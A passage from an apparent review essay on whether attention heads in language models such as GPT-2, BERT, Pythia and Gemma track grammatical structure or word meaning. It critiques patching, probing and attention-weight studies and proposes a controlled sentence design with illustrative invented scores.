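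A head at "liked" could get information about "who" from words in between, such as "teacher", which can pick it up in lower layers. Patching a head's output doesn't distinguish this route from direct attention to "who".

Larger Pythia models and both Gemma models also shared heads across the constructions, but this sharing may be limited. Kimura, Oseki and Sugawara, in *言語モデルにおける統語的長距離依存関係の内部操作*, patched models on four types of long-distance grammatical link and found that small models used one operation for all four, while larger models increasingly used separate ones. Both results can hold if a large model has one mechanism for displaced objects and others for different links.

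Kumon and Yanaka found no shared mechanism for "any" and "ever". These words usually need a negation, a question or a similar context, so "No patient liked any" is a better start to a sentence than "The patient liked any". The important components varied across the eight contexts they tested, and in sentences with "No" some of them were in earlier layers. Kumon and Yanaka suggest that these words depend on a mixture of grammar and meaning that differs between contexts. That is plausible, but they didn't vary grammar and meaning separately.

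### Turning the heads up

Kumon and Yanaka next multiplied the three heads' outputs by factors of up to 2 and tested Pythia 1B on the grammar benchmark BLiMP. Accuracy on displaced objects rose, or stayed the same where it was already near the maximum. It also rose for displaced subjects, which weren't in the sentences used to find the heads.

Other areas of grammar also improved, including sentences with "any". The gains in subject–verb agreement all came from sentences with a distractor, like "the author next to the senators". Kumon and Yanaka infer that the heads may track sentence structure in general. If so, the heads help the model ignore a noun with the wrong number. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that they ignore a noun whose meaning suits the verb.

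The paper doesn't report amplifying other heads, so it is unclear how much of the improvement is specific to these three. Amplifying the equivalent heads in Gemma 3 1B raised accuracy from 52.3% to 54.9% (guessing gets 50%) on HANS, a test of whether one sentence follows from another.

### A trained method and its trouble with new words

Earlier studies of displaced objects used distributed alignment search, which replaces only part of a component's output. The researcher trains a vector $a$ that marks one direction in the output, then changes the base output $h_b$ to match the source output $h_s$ in that direction alone:

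$$h_b + (h_s \cdot a - h_b \cdot a)\,a$$

Training adjusts $a$ so that the change makes the model predict the source's next word as often as possible. But $a$ may fit the training sentences rather than the mechanism the model normally uses.

Kumon and Yanaka trained directions on some constructions and tested them on one they had left out. The results from these directions changed considerably on new vocabulary, while those from patching stayed consistent. Even with familiar words, the directions gave lower scores than patching for the layers' attention outputs, especially in the early and middle layers. A researcher relying on the directions could have concluded that later layers contribute more. The two methods agreed better on single heads.

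This matters for the best existing hint that the mechanism is sensitive to meaning. Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, trained directions on the same seven constructions and found that they transferred between constructions, but much less to subject–verb agreement or to sentences where the choice between a full stop and "him" depended only on whether the verb takes an object. Even within a single construction, though, transfer was weaker when one displaced object was living and the other wasn't, as with "who" and "what". Desai and Nair (2026), in *Filling in the Mechanisms*, found the same effect in a GPT-2-sized model trained on about 100 million words, where matching the two objects in this respect raised the score by 0.67 on average.

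One explanation is that the model processes living and nonliving objects differently. Another is that a trained direction may work less well on unfamiliar words, since switching between living and nonliving objects also changes the words. Patching the three heads with "who" and "what" sentences would be a better test.

Word meaning may also affect whether the link forms. English speakers accept "I know what she looked down and saw" more readily than "I know what she drank whiskey and played". *Causal Drawbridges* (Boguraev and Mahowald, 2026) compared 25 models with people's ratings of such sentences and found correlations between 0.54 and 0.80. In three of the models, directions trained on ordinary questions worked better on the sentences where the model showed a stronger link. The words between "what" and the final verb can therefore partly block the usual mechanism.

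This may still be a grammatical effect, because the acceptable sentences tend to begin with a verb that has no object, like "looked". Boguraev and Mahowald acknowledge that they can't rule this out. The displaced object in their sentences is always "what", so how well a particular noun suits the verb is never a factor.

### Adding the plate and the cup

Kumon and Yanaka's comparison makes a grammatical mechanism more likely than factual recall. But their sentences have no second noun chosen to suit the verb, so the comparison doesn't show whether plausibility also affects the three heads.

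Their measure also doesn't show which noun the model takes to be the object. A full stop after "liked" suggests that the model treats the object as already supplied, so a head could score highly by passing on only the fact that the object has appeared. The capital-city task requires the model to distinguish Paris from Rome, so the two tasks differ in more than whether they test grammar or knowledge.

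The cleft offers a way to add the butler sentences. The source would be "It was the plate that the butler with the cup accidentally shattered", and the base "It was clear that the butler with the cup accidentally shattered". Replacing "plate" with "letter" and "cup" with "tie" gives four source–base pairs, and each head gets a score for each pair. Three imaginary heads might score as follows:

| Imaginary head signals | plate, cup | plate, tie | letter, cup | letter, tie |
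|---|---|---|---|---|
| that an object has been displaced | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| the same, but more strongly if it suits the verb | 2.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| that any earlier noun suits the verb | 0.5 | 2.0 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

The third head scores low in the first column because the cup is also in the base sentence. The head already signals a suitable noun there, so the patch adds little. In the last two columns, the source has no suitable noun that the base lacks.

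The test would work best with verbs that nearly always need an object, such as "wore". "Shattered" doesn't need one, as in "the cup shattered", so a full stop after it is less informative.

A second experiment could patch between "letter" and "plate" and measure the verb's surprisal. The patch would have to go in at "accidentally", where the model predicts the verb, or earlier. This experiment would show how much of the plausibility effect each head carries, without setting anything to zero. Doing the same with "tie" and "cup" would show whether the same heads carry the distractor's effect.

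*A Circuit for Plural Reference* (2026) uses patching in a similar way in Qwen3 and GPT-2 models. The researchers replaced a head's output with its output from a prompt whose second noun is less likely to be mentioned together with the first. If the probability of a plural pronoun fell, they took the head to be involved in choosing it. Patching can therefore isolate contrasts in meaning as well as grammar.

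### Sentences with two possible structures

In "After the politician signed the bill", the bill could be what the politician signed or the subject of the next clause, as in "After the politician signed, the bill was...". A comma after "bill" fits the first reading, and "was" fits the second. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (Hanna and Mueller, 2025) uses such sentences to test whether models rely on grammar or on surface cues.

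They used sparse autoencoders to break the activations of Pythia-70m and Gemma-2-2b into features, estimated how much each feature affected the choice between the two continuations, and labeled the most influential ones by hand. For Pythia-70m, this gave 65 features for sentences like the one about the bill and 155 for sentences like "The guitarist knew the song", which can also continue with "was".

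Most features in the lower layers detected single words, such as "the", and some of these affected the model's choice for no obvious grammatical reason. Many features in the upper layers detected subjects, objects or the ends of clauses. Features for both readings were active at once, so the model hadn't settled on one structure.

To check that the grammatical features mattered, Hanna and Mueller switched the subject features on and the object features off at "bill", and adjusted the features for the ends of clauses. Pythia-70m then gave "was" a higher probability than the comma. Changing the same number of random features had almost no effect. Hanna and Mueller got the same results on a larger set with nearly 8,000 sentences of each type.

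These features are only part of the mechanism. When Hanna and Mueller kept them and removed most of the others, Pythia-70m showed 20% of its normal preference on one sentence type and 348% on the other. The 348% probably means they missed many features that weaken the preference.

One of the object features is grammatical but would be a poor way to tell the verb's object from the distractor in the butler sentences. It responds mainly to objects and to nouns in prepositional phrases, so it could be active on "cup" in "with the cup" as well as on "plate".

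The experiment also didn't vary how plausible the noun was as the verb's object. Hanna and Mueller forced one reading by replacing the verb "signed" with "rejected" or "arrived". Changing the noun instead, as in "After the politician signed the river", would show whether the object features weaken when the noun doesn't suit the verb.

They also asked Gemma-2-2b questions about completed sentences, such as "Did the boy feed the chicken?" after "The boy fed the chicken smiled", where the right answer is no. The model answered 83.3% correctly for one sentence type and 70.9% for the other, but the features it used hardly overlapped with those that had guided its next-word predictions (0% and 0.2%). Many of the features behind the answers simply favored "Yes" or "No". Heads that link "plate" to "shattered" during prediction might therefore play little part in how a model answers a question about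 what the butler broke.

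## What each design controls and what a stricter test needs

To separate grammar from meaning, a researcher would have to vary a noun's role and its plausibility independently, without changing the words or their positions. None of the main experiments on attention heads does this. Ryu varied plausibility within each role but didn't compare the roles. Denning and colleagues varied the roles but not plausibility, and McGee and Blank usually changed both at once.

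| Study | What varies | What stays the same | How the heads were chosen | Causal test | Main rival explanation left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sashida and colleagues | nothing (ordinary parsed text) | nothing, though one scoring leaves out adjacent words | best match to the parse | yes, by flattening attention | position and word meaning |
| Ryu | plausibility of the object or the distractor | verb, positions and all other words | over 70% preference for plausible nouns in both roles | yes, by zeroing, on the same sentences | relatedness, or a liking for certain nouns |
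| McGee and Blank | plausibility, mostly by swapping two nouns | sentence structure, and the words where nouns swap | best match to the parse | no | predictability, or a liking for certain nouns |
| Denning and colleagues | who acts on whom, and sentence structure | the main words and their plausibility | accuracy of a classifier on each head's weights | no | lower layers have already worked out the roles |
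| Kumon and Yanaka | whether an object has been displaced | most other words | effect of patching on the next word | yes, by patching | the head signals that there is an object, but not which noun it is |

Four further problems affect several of these studies at once.

### Competition for attention

Because the weights from any one word add up to 1, a distractor can gain weight just because another noun loses it. Suppose "shattered" gives the dependent a score of 2 and the distractor a score of 1, and the exponentials of all the other scores add up to 10. The distractor's weight is

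$$\frac{e^1}{e^2 + e^1 + 10} = \frac{2.72}{20.11} = 0.135$$

If an implausible noun replaces the dependent and scores 0, the total falls to 13.72. The distractor's weight then rises by almost half, to 0.198, although its own score is still 1.

This affects two of McGee and Blank's distractor results (BERT's objects of prepositions and GPT-2's subjects) but not the others. Their logit transformation doesn't remove the problem, because it compares a weight with the rest of the word's attention. In the example, the distractor's logit rises from −1.86 to −1.40.

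Ryu's accuracy score largely avoids this problem. "Plate" and "letter" have the same competitors, and so do "cup" and "tie", so the noun with the higher score also gets the higher weight. This holds exactly only in layer 0, because in higher layers the competitors' vectors can change with the noun. Parse-matching also avoids the problem, because the word with the largest score always has the largest weight.

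For BERT's best role-tracking head, Denning and colleagues compared the verb's attention to the agent with its attention to the patient, both of which are shares of the verb's total attention. They also compared patients' attention to agents with agents' attention to patients. This second comparison is harder to interpret because the weights come from different words, each with its own total and its own competitors for attention.

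Competition can even produce an interaction that isn't there. Give "cup" a score of 1 and "tie" a score of 0, whichever object the sentence has:

| Object's score | Weight on "cup" | Weight on "tie" | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (plate) | 0.135 | 0.054 | 0.081 |
| 0 (letter) | 0.198 | 0.083 | 0.115 |

The score for "cup" is one point higher than the score for "tie" in both rows. In the weights, however, the distractor's plausibility seems to matter more when the object is implausible, which is the pattern Cunnings and Sturt found in readers. A researcher who subtracts one plausibility effect from another should therefore use scores instead of weights.

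The logarithm of the ratio of two weights gives the difference between their scores:

$$\ln\frac{\alpha_{ij}}{\alpha_{ik}} = s_{ij} - s_{ik}$$

The shared total also cancels in Timkey and Linzen's relative attention, so the measure depends only on the difference between the two nouns' scores. But it doesn't distinguish a lower score for one noun from a higher score for the other, so a design meant to identify which noun changed has to keep one of them constant.

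The size of the problem also depends on the head. If an attention sink takes nearly all the attention, so that the other exponentials add up to 1,000 instead of 10, the distractor's weight rises only from 0.00269 to 0.00271.

### Information that has already moved

In the first layer, "cup" can attend to "plate", so its vector may contain information about "plate" from the second layer onward. In BERT, "plate" can also attend to "cup", so its vector may likewise contain information about "cup".

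A head's score for "cup" then has two parts. If $x$ is the vector for the word itself, $m$ is what lower layers have added, and $W_K$ is the matrix that produces keys, then

$$s_{\text{cup}} = \frac{q \cdot W_K x + q \cdot W_K m}{\sqrt{d_k}}$$

(The model rescales vectors before this step, which I leave out of the formula because it doesn't affect the argument.)

This weakens the distractor comparison. GPT-2 has early heads that may connect similar words. If such a head links "cup" to "plate" more strongly than it links "tie" to "plate", the vector at "cup" will contain more information about "plate", the verb's object, than the vector at "tie" does. A later head that selects only for the verb's object could then attend more to "cup" than to "tie", and so appear to respond to meaning regardless of grammar.

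The butler sentences allow a partial check. When the object is "letter", there is no plate for "cup" to resemble, so a preference that arises this way should shrink. Ryu scored the distractors with both kinds of object but didn't report the results separately. A more direct check would be to block attention from "cup" and "tie" to the earlier noun in the lower layers, by setting the attention scores to minus infinity, and test whether the later head still prefers "cup".

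A low weight on "plate" can mislead as well, since the verb may get information about the plate by way of "accidentally" or "butler".

### The distractor is always closer

"Plate" comes eight words before "shattered" and "cup" comes only two words before it, so a head that attends more to recent words will favour "cup". If "plate" still gets more attention, that is fairly good evidence that the head is following the grammatical link. If "cup" gets more, the reason could be its meaning or its position.

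Two older reading experiments, both described by Cunnings and Sturt, suggest ways around this. In 1996 Traxler and Pickering compared "the book that the author wrote" with "the city that the author wrote", in longer sentences where the noun turned out to belong with a later word. Readers slowed down at "wrote" after "city", so they had tried to read the city as the thing written. In "the city that the author who wrote", the noun is only one word further from the verb, but grammar rules out that link, and readers took about as long with either noun. A head that attends more to "book" than to "city" in both kinds of sentence isn't relying on the link.

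Van Dyke and McElree put the distractors outside the sentence. In their 2006 experiment, people memorised words such as "table", "sink" and "truck" and then read "It was the boat that the guy who lived by the sea sailed" or the same sentence with "fixed". The memorised things can all be fixed but not sailed. Readers were slower at "fixed" than at "sailed" when they had the words to remember, and showed no difference when they didn't. For a language model, the list could precede the sentence, which would put the distractors further from the verb than the object is. Because the design changes the verb and keeps the nouns, a bias toward certain nouns can't produce the effect.

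### Related but implausible nouns

A head that matched words by relatedness might connect "ate" with "beer" almost as strongly as with "bread". The butler sentences can't reveal such a head, because the plausible nouns are probably also the more related ones in both roles.

Ryu's paper is about plausibility, but it explains the distractor comparison as a way to find heads that "work for semantically related tokens". The second description may well be more accurate.

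An easy first step would be to collect relatedness ratings for the existing materials. Thirty-two sets of four nouns give 128 noun-verb pairs. But if relatedness and plausibility rise and fall together in most of these pairs, a regression can't separate the two, and the test will need new sentences.

### Taking the sense out of sentences

Another approach is to remove word meaning as a clue to the structure. In *Do Syntactic Probes Probe Syntax?*, Maudslay and Cotterell (2021) replaced words in parsed English sentences with pseudowords, which look like English but mean nothing. They kept the grammatical endings, so the original parse still applied. They called the results Jabberwocky sentences, after Lewis Carroll's poem.

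They trained two kinds of probe on ordinary sentences, using the large versions of BERT, GPT-2 and RoBERTa, and then tested them on the Jabberwocky versions. The share of links that one probe recovered fell by an average of 15.4 percentage points, though BERT still scored 20.4 points above a baseline that used only each word and its position. With the other probe, a structural one, BERT's lead over a baseline that does not use the words fell by 53% and RoBERTa's by 77%, while GPT-2 did slightly worse than a rule that links each word to its neighbour.

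The probes evidently used meaning, but how much grammar the models had lost is less clear, and Maudslay and Cotterell decline to draw a conclusion. They note that the probes weren't trained on Jabberwocky because there weren't enough pseudowords. The pseudowords were also new to the models, which probably had to split many of them into unfamiliar pieces. This could hurt performance for reasons unrelated to meaning.

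Real words in senseless combinations avoid that problem. Arps, Kallmeyer and colleagues (2023), in *Multilingual Nonce Dependency Treebanks*, replaced each content word with another of the same part of speech that occurs elsewhere with the same kinds of grammatical links to the words around it. They did this in Arabic, English, French, German and Russian, with extra rules for each language, such as changing "an" to "a" when "bicycle" replaces "apple".

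The English results show a much smaller loss. The scores are the percentage of words for which a probe found the right governing word.

| Model | Ordinary sentences | Substituted words | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa | 70.9 | 67.3 | 3.6 |
| GPT-2 | 53.1 | 49.5 | 3.6 |
| multilingual BERT | 74.2 | 70.4 | 3.8 |
| mGPT (a multilingual GPT) | 58.9 | 53.4 | 5.5 |

The largest drop in any language was 12.6 points, for mGPT in Arabic. Even these figures may overstate the role of meaning, because some of the new sentences are ungrammatical. In small samples, raters accepted 78% of the English sentences, 73% of the German and 87% of the French. The corresponding rates for an older substitution method were 36%, 10% and 0%.

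Arps and colleagues conclude that the probe learns syntax independently of semantics. Judging by their figures, it keeps most of its performance when word combinations don't make sense. But the substitution preserves some useful information about meaning. A word can replace a subject only if it was a subject elsewhere, so many of the new subjects will still be people. A probe or attention head biased towards living subjects would still benefit from that bias.

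The difference between 15.4 and 3.6 points doesn't measure the effect of pseudowords alone, because the two studies used different probes, scores and model sizes. Neither study scored attention heads, though this would be easy because the substituted sentences come with parse trees. A head whose score collapsed on those sentences would be a poor candidate for a grammar head. If the score held up, the head would still need a distractor test, because a noun whose meaning suggests the wrong link is harder to handle than a sentence whose meaning merely gives no help.

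### Averaging over structure or over meaning

In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) tried to separate syntactic from semantic information in a model's vectors. They worked mainly with DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters, and represented each sentence by combining its tokens' vectors.

To isolate structure, they averaged the vectors of sentences that share a sequence of word classes but have unrelated meanings, like "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "A clever fox hid behind a bush". To isolate meaning, they averaged a sentence's translations into six languages. They call these averages centroids. If $X$ is a sentence's vector and $S$ is a centroid, they removed the part of $X$ that points in the direction of $S$:

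$$X - \frac{X \cdot S}{|S|^2}\,S$$

They then tested what was left in two ways. A classifier had to identify the sequence of word classes, and a search had to find the sentence's English paraphrase among all the paraphrases, with a hit if it came in the top three. These are the best results from any layer:

| Removed from the vector | Word classes identified | Paraphrase found |
|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.85 | 0.85 |
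| structure centroid | 0.10 | 0.90 |
| meaning centroid | 0.85 | 0.66 |

Removing the centroids of other sentences made little difference. So the two kinds of information are at least partly separable, and in these tests the separation works in both directions.

A further test, which measured whether matched sentences have the same near neighbours, gave a less symmetrical result. Removing meaning hardly affected the similarity of sentences with the same structure, but removing structure made paraphrases less similar, especially in the middle layers. Acevedo and colleagues suggest that structure is the more independent of the two. They may be right, but removing structure slightly improved the paraphrase search, so the asymmetry depends on how one measures meaning.

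The larger difficulty for the question about heads is deciding what counts as structure. As Acevedo and colleagues acknowledge, sentences with the same word classes can differ in structure. In "I ate the mango with a spoon", the last phrase goes with the verb, but in "I liked the twist in the plot", it goes with a noun. The links that distinguish "plate" from "cup" are of this kind. "The lawyer saved the author" and "The author saved the lawyer" would also share a structure centroid, so information about who saved whom would count as meaning.

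The method could still be useful for heads. One could average a head's scores over many sentences with the same parse and unrelated words. The average would reflect grammar and position, and the deviations from it would reflect the words.

### A stricter design

A better test would give each noun both roles at the same distance from the verb. This is possible even in GPT-2, where both nouns have to come first:

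| Role of "bread" | Words back from the verb | Sentence |
|---|---|---|
| object | 10 | Then Sue remembered the bread that the butler with the ring so very quickly ate. |
| distractor | 10 | The man with the bread had very clearly remembered the ring that Tom quickly ate. |
| object | 4 | The man with the ring had very clearly remembered the bread that Tom quickly ate. |
| distractor | 4 | Then Sue remembered the ring that the butler with the bread so very quickly ate. |

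All four sentences have 15 words, and the nouns are always the fifth and eleventh. Each noun is the object in one kind of sentence and the distractor in the other, so averaging over the four sentences cancels the effects of position and of the surrounding words. "Ring" is implausible with the verb in all four sentences and serves as a fixed point of comparison.

Adding versions with "beer" in place of "bread" and "drank" in place of "ate" gives 16 sentences per set. Each noun then suits one verb but not the other, which cancels out any tendency of a head to attend more to "bread" regardless of the verb. Both nouns are related to both verbs, so relatedness varies much less than plausibility across the pairings. Human ratings would have to confirm this for every set.

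For each sentence, let $a$ be the logarithm of the test noun's weight divided by the weight on "ring". This removes the effect of competition from other words. After averaging over the two positions, the plausibility effect in role $r$ is

$$P_r = \tfrac{1}{2}\Big\{\big[a_r(\text{bread, ate}) - a_r(\text{beer, ate})\big] - \big[a_r(\text{bread, drank}) - a_r(\text{beer, drank})\big]\Big\}$$

Here are invented values of $a$ for one head:

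| Role | bread, ate | beer, ate | bread, drank | beer, drank | Average | $P_r$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| object | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.5 | 0.8 |
| distractor | −1.0 | −1.2 | −1.3 | −0.9 | −1.1 | 0.3 |

Grammar contributes half the difference between the averages, 1.3. It is half because "ring" takes the other role each time. Plausibility adds 0.8 to an object's score and 0.3 to a distractor's, so the interaction is 0.5. This head follows grammar and also responds to meaning in both roles, more strongly when the noun is the verb's object. A purely grammatical head would have a large grammar effect and two plausibility effects near zero.

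A second group of sets would vary relatedness and keep every pair implausible. "Menu" is related to "ate" and "map" to "drove", but nobody eats menus or drives maps. With these words in the same frames, the formula gives the effect of relatedness alone. Instruments such as "fork" wouldn't work, because in "the butler with the fork so very quickly ate" the fork has an obvious role in the eating.

The 16 sentences in a set share most of their words, so the analysis should use one interaction value per set and test whether the average across sets differs from zero. If the true average is half the standard deviation between sets, about 34 sets would give an 80% chance of detecting it for one head chosen in advance. Correcting for tests of all 144 heads in GPT-2 small raises that to about 85 sets. Choosing five heads on one group of sets and testing only those on another would be more efficient,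 and would need about 50 sets in the second group.

The causal test should use those held-out sets as well. Ryu chose and disabled heads on the same sentences, so any peculiarity of those sentences could have affected both steps. Kumon and Yanaka used a separate test vocabulary, which comes closer to a real check.

Since attention from the verb can only affect later words, the test needs a continuation that depends on the object. One option is to put both food and drink in the sentence, as in "the bread that the butler with the beer so very quickly ate", and follow it with "What the butler ate was the". The source sentence for patching swaps "bread" and "beer". A researcher would replace one head's output at the first "ate" with its output from the source sentence and measure how far the odds move from "bread" towards "beer".

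If the head passes on the grammatical object, its output comes from "bread" in one sentence and "beer" in the other, and the patch should shift the prediction. If it passes on whatever is edible, its output comes mainly from "bread" both times, and the patch should change the prediction little. The ordinary preference for "bread" after "ate" doesn't affect the result, because the measure compares the odds before and after the patch.

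A null result would be informative only if the model uses what it has stored at "ate". To check this, the researcher should first patch the whole vector there. If that changes nothing, the model probably goes back to the nouns directly when it completes the second sentence, and the researcher has to measure at a later word. Patching other heads in the same layer and measuring surprisal on unrelated text would show whether an effect is specific to the chosen head.
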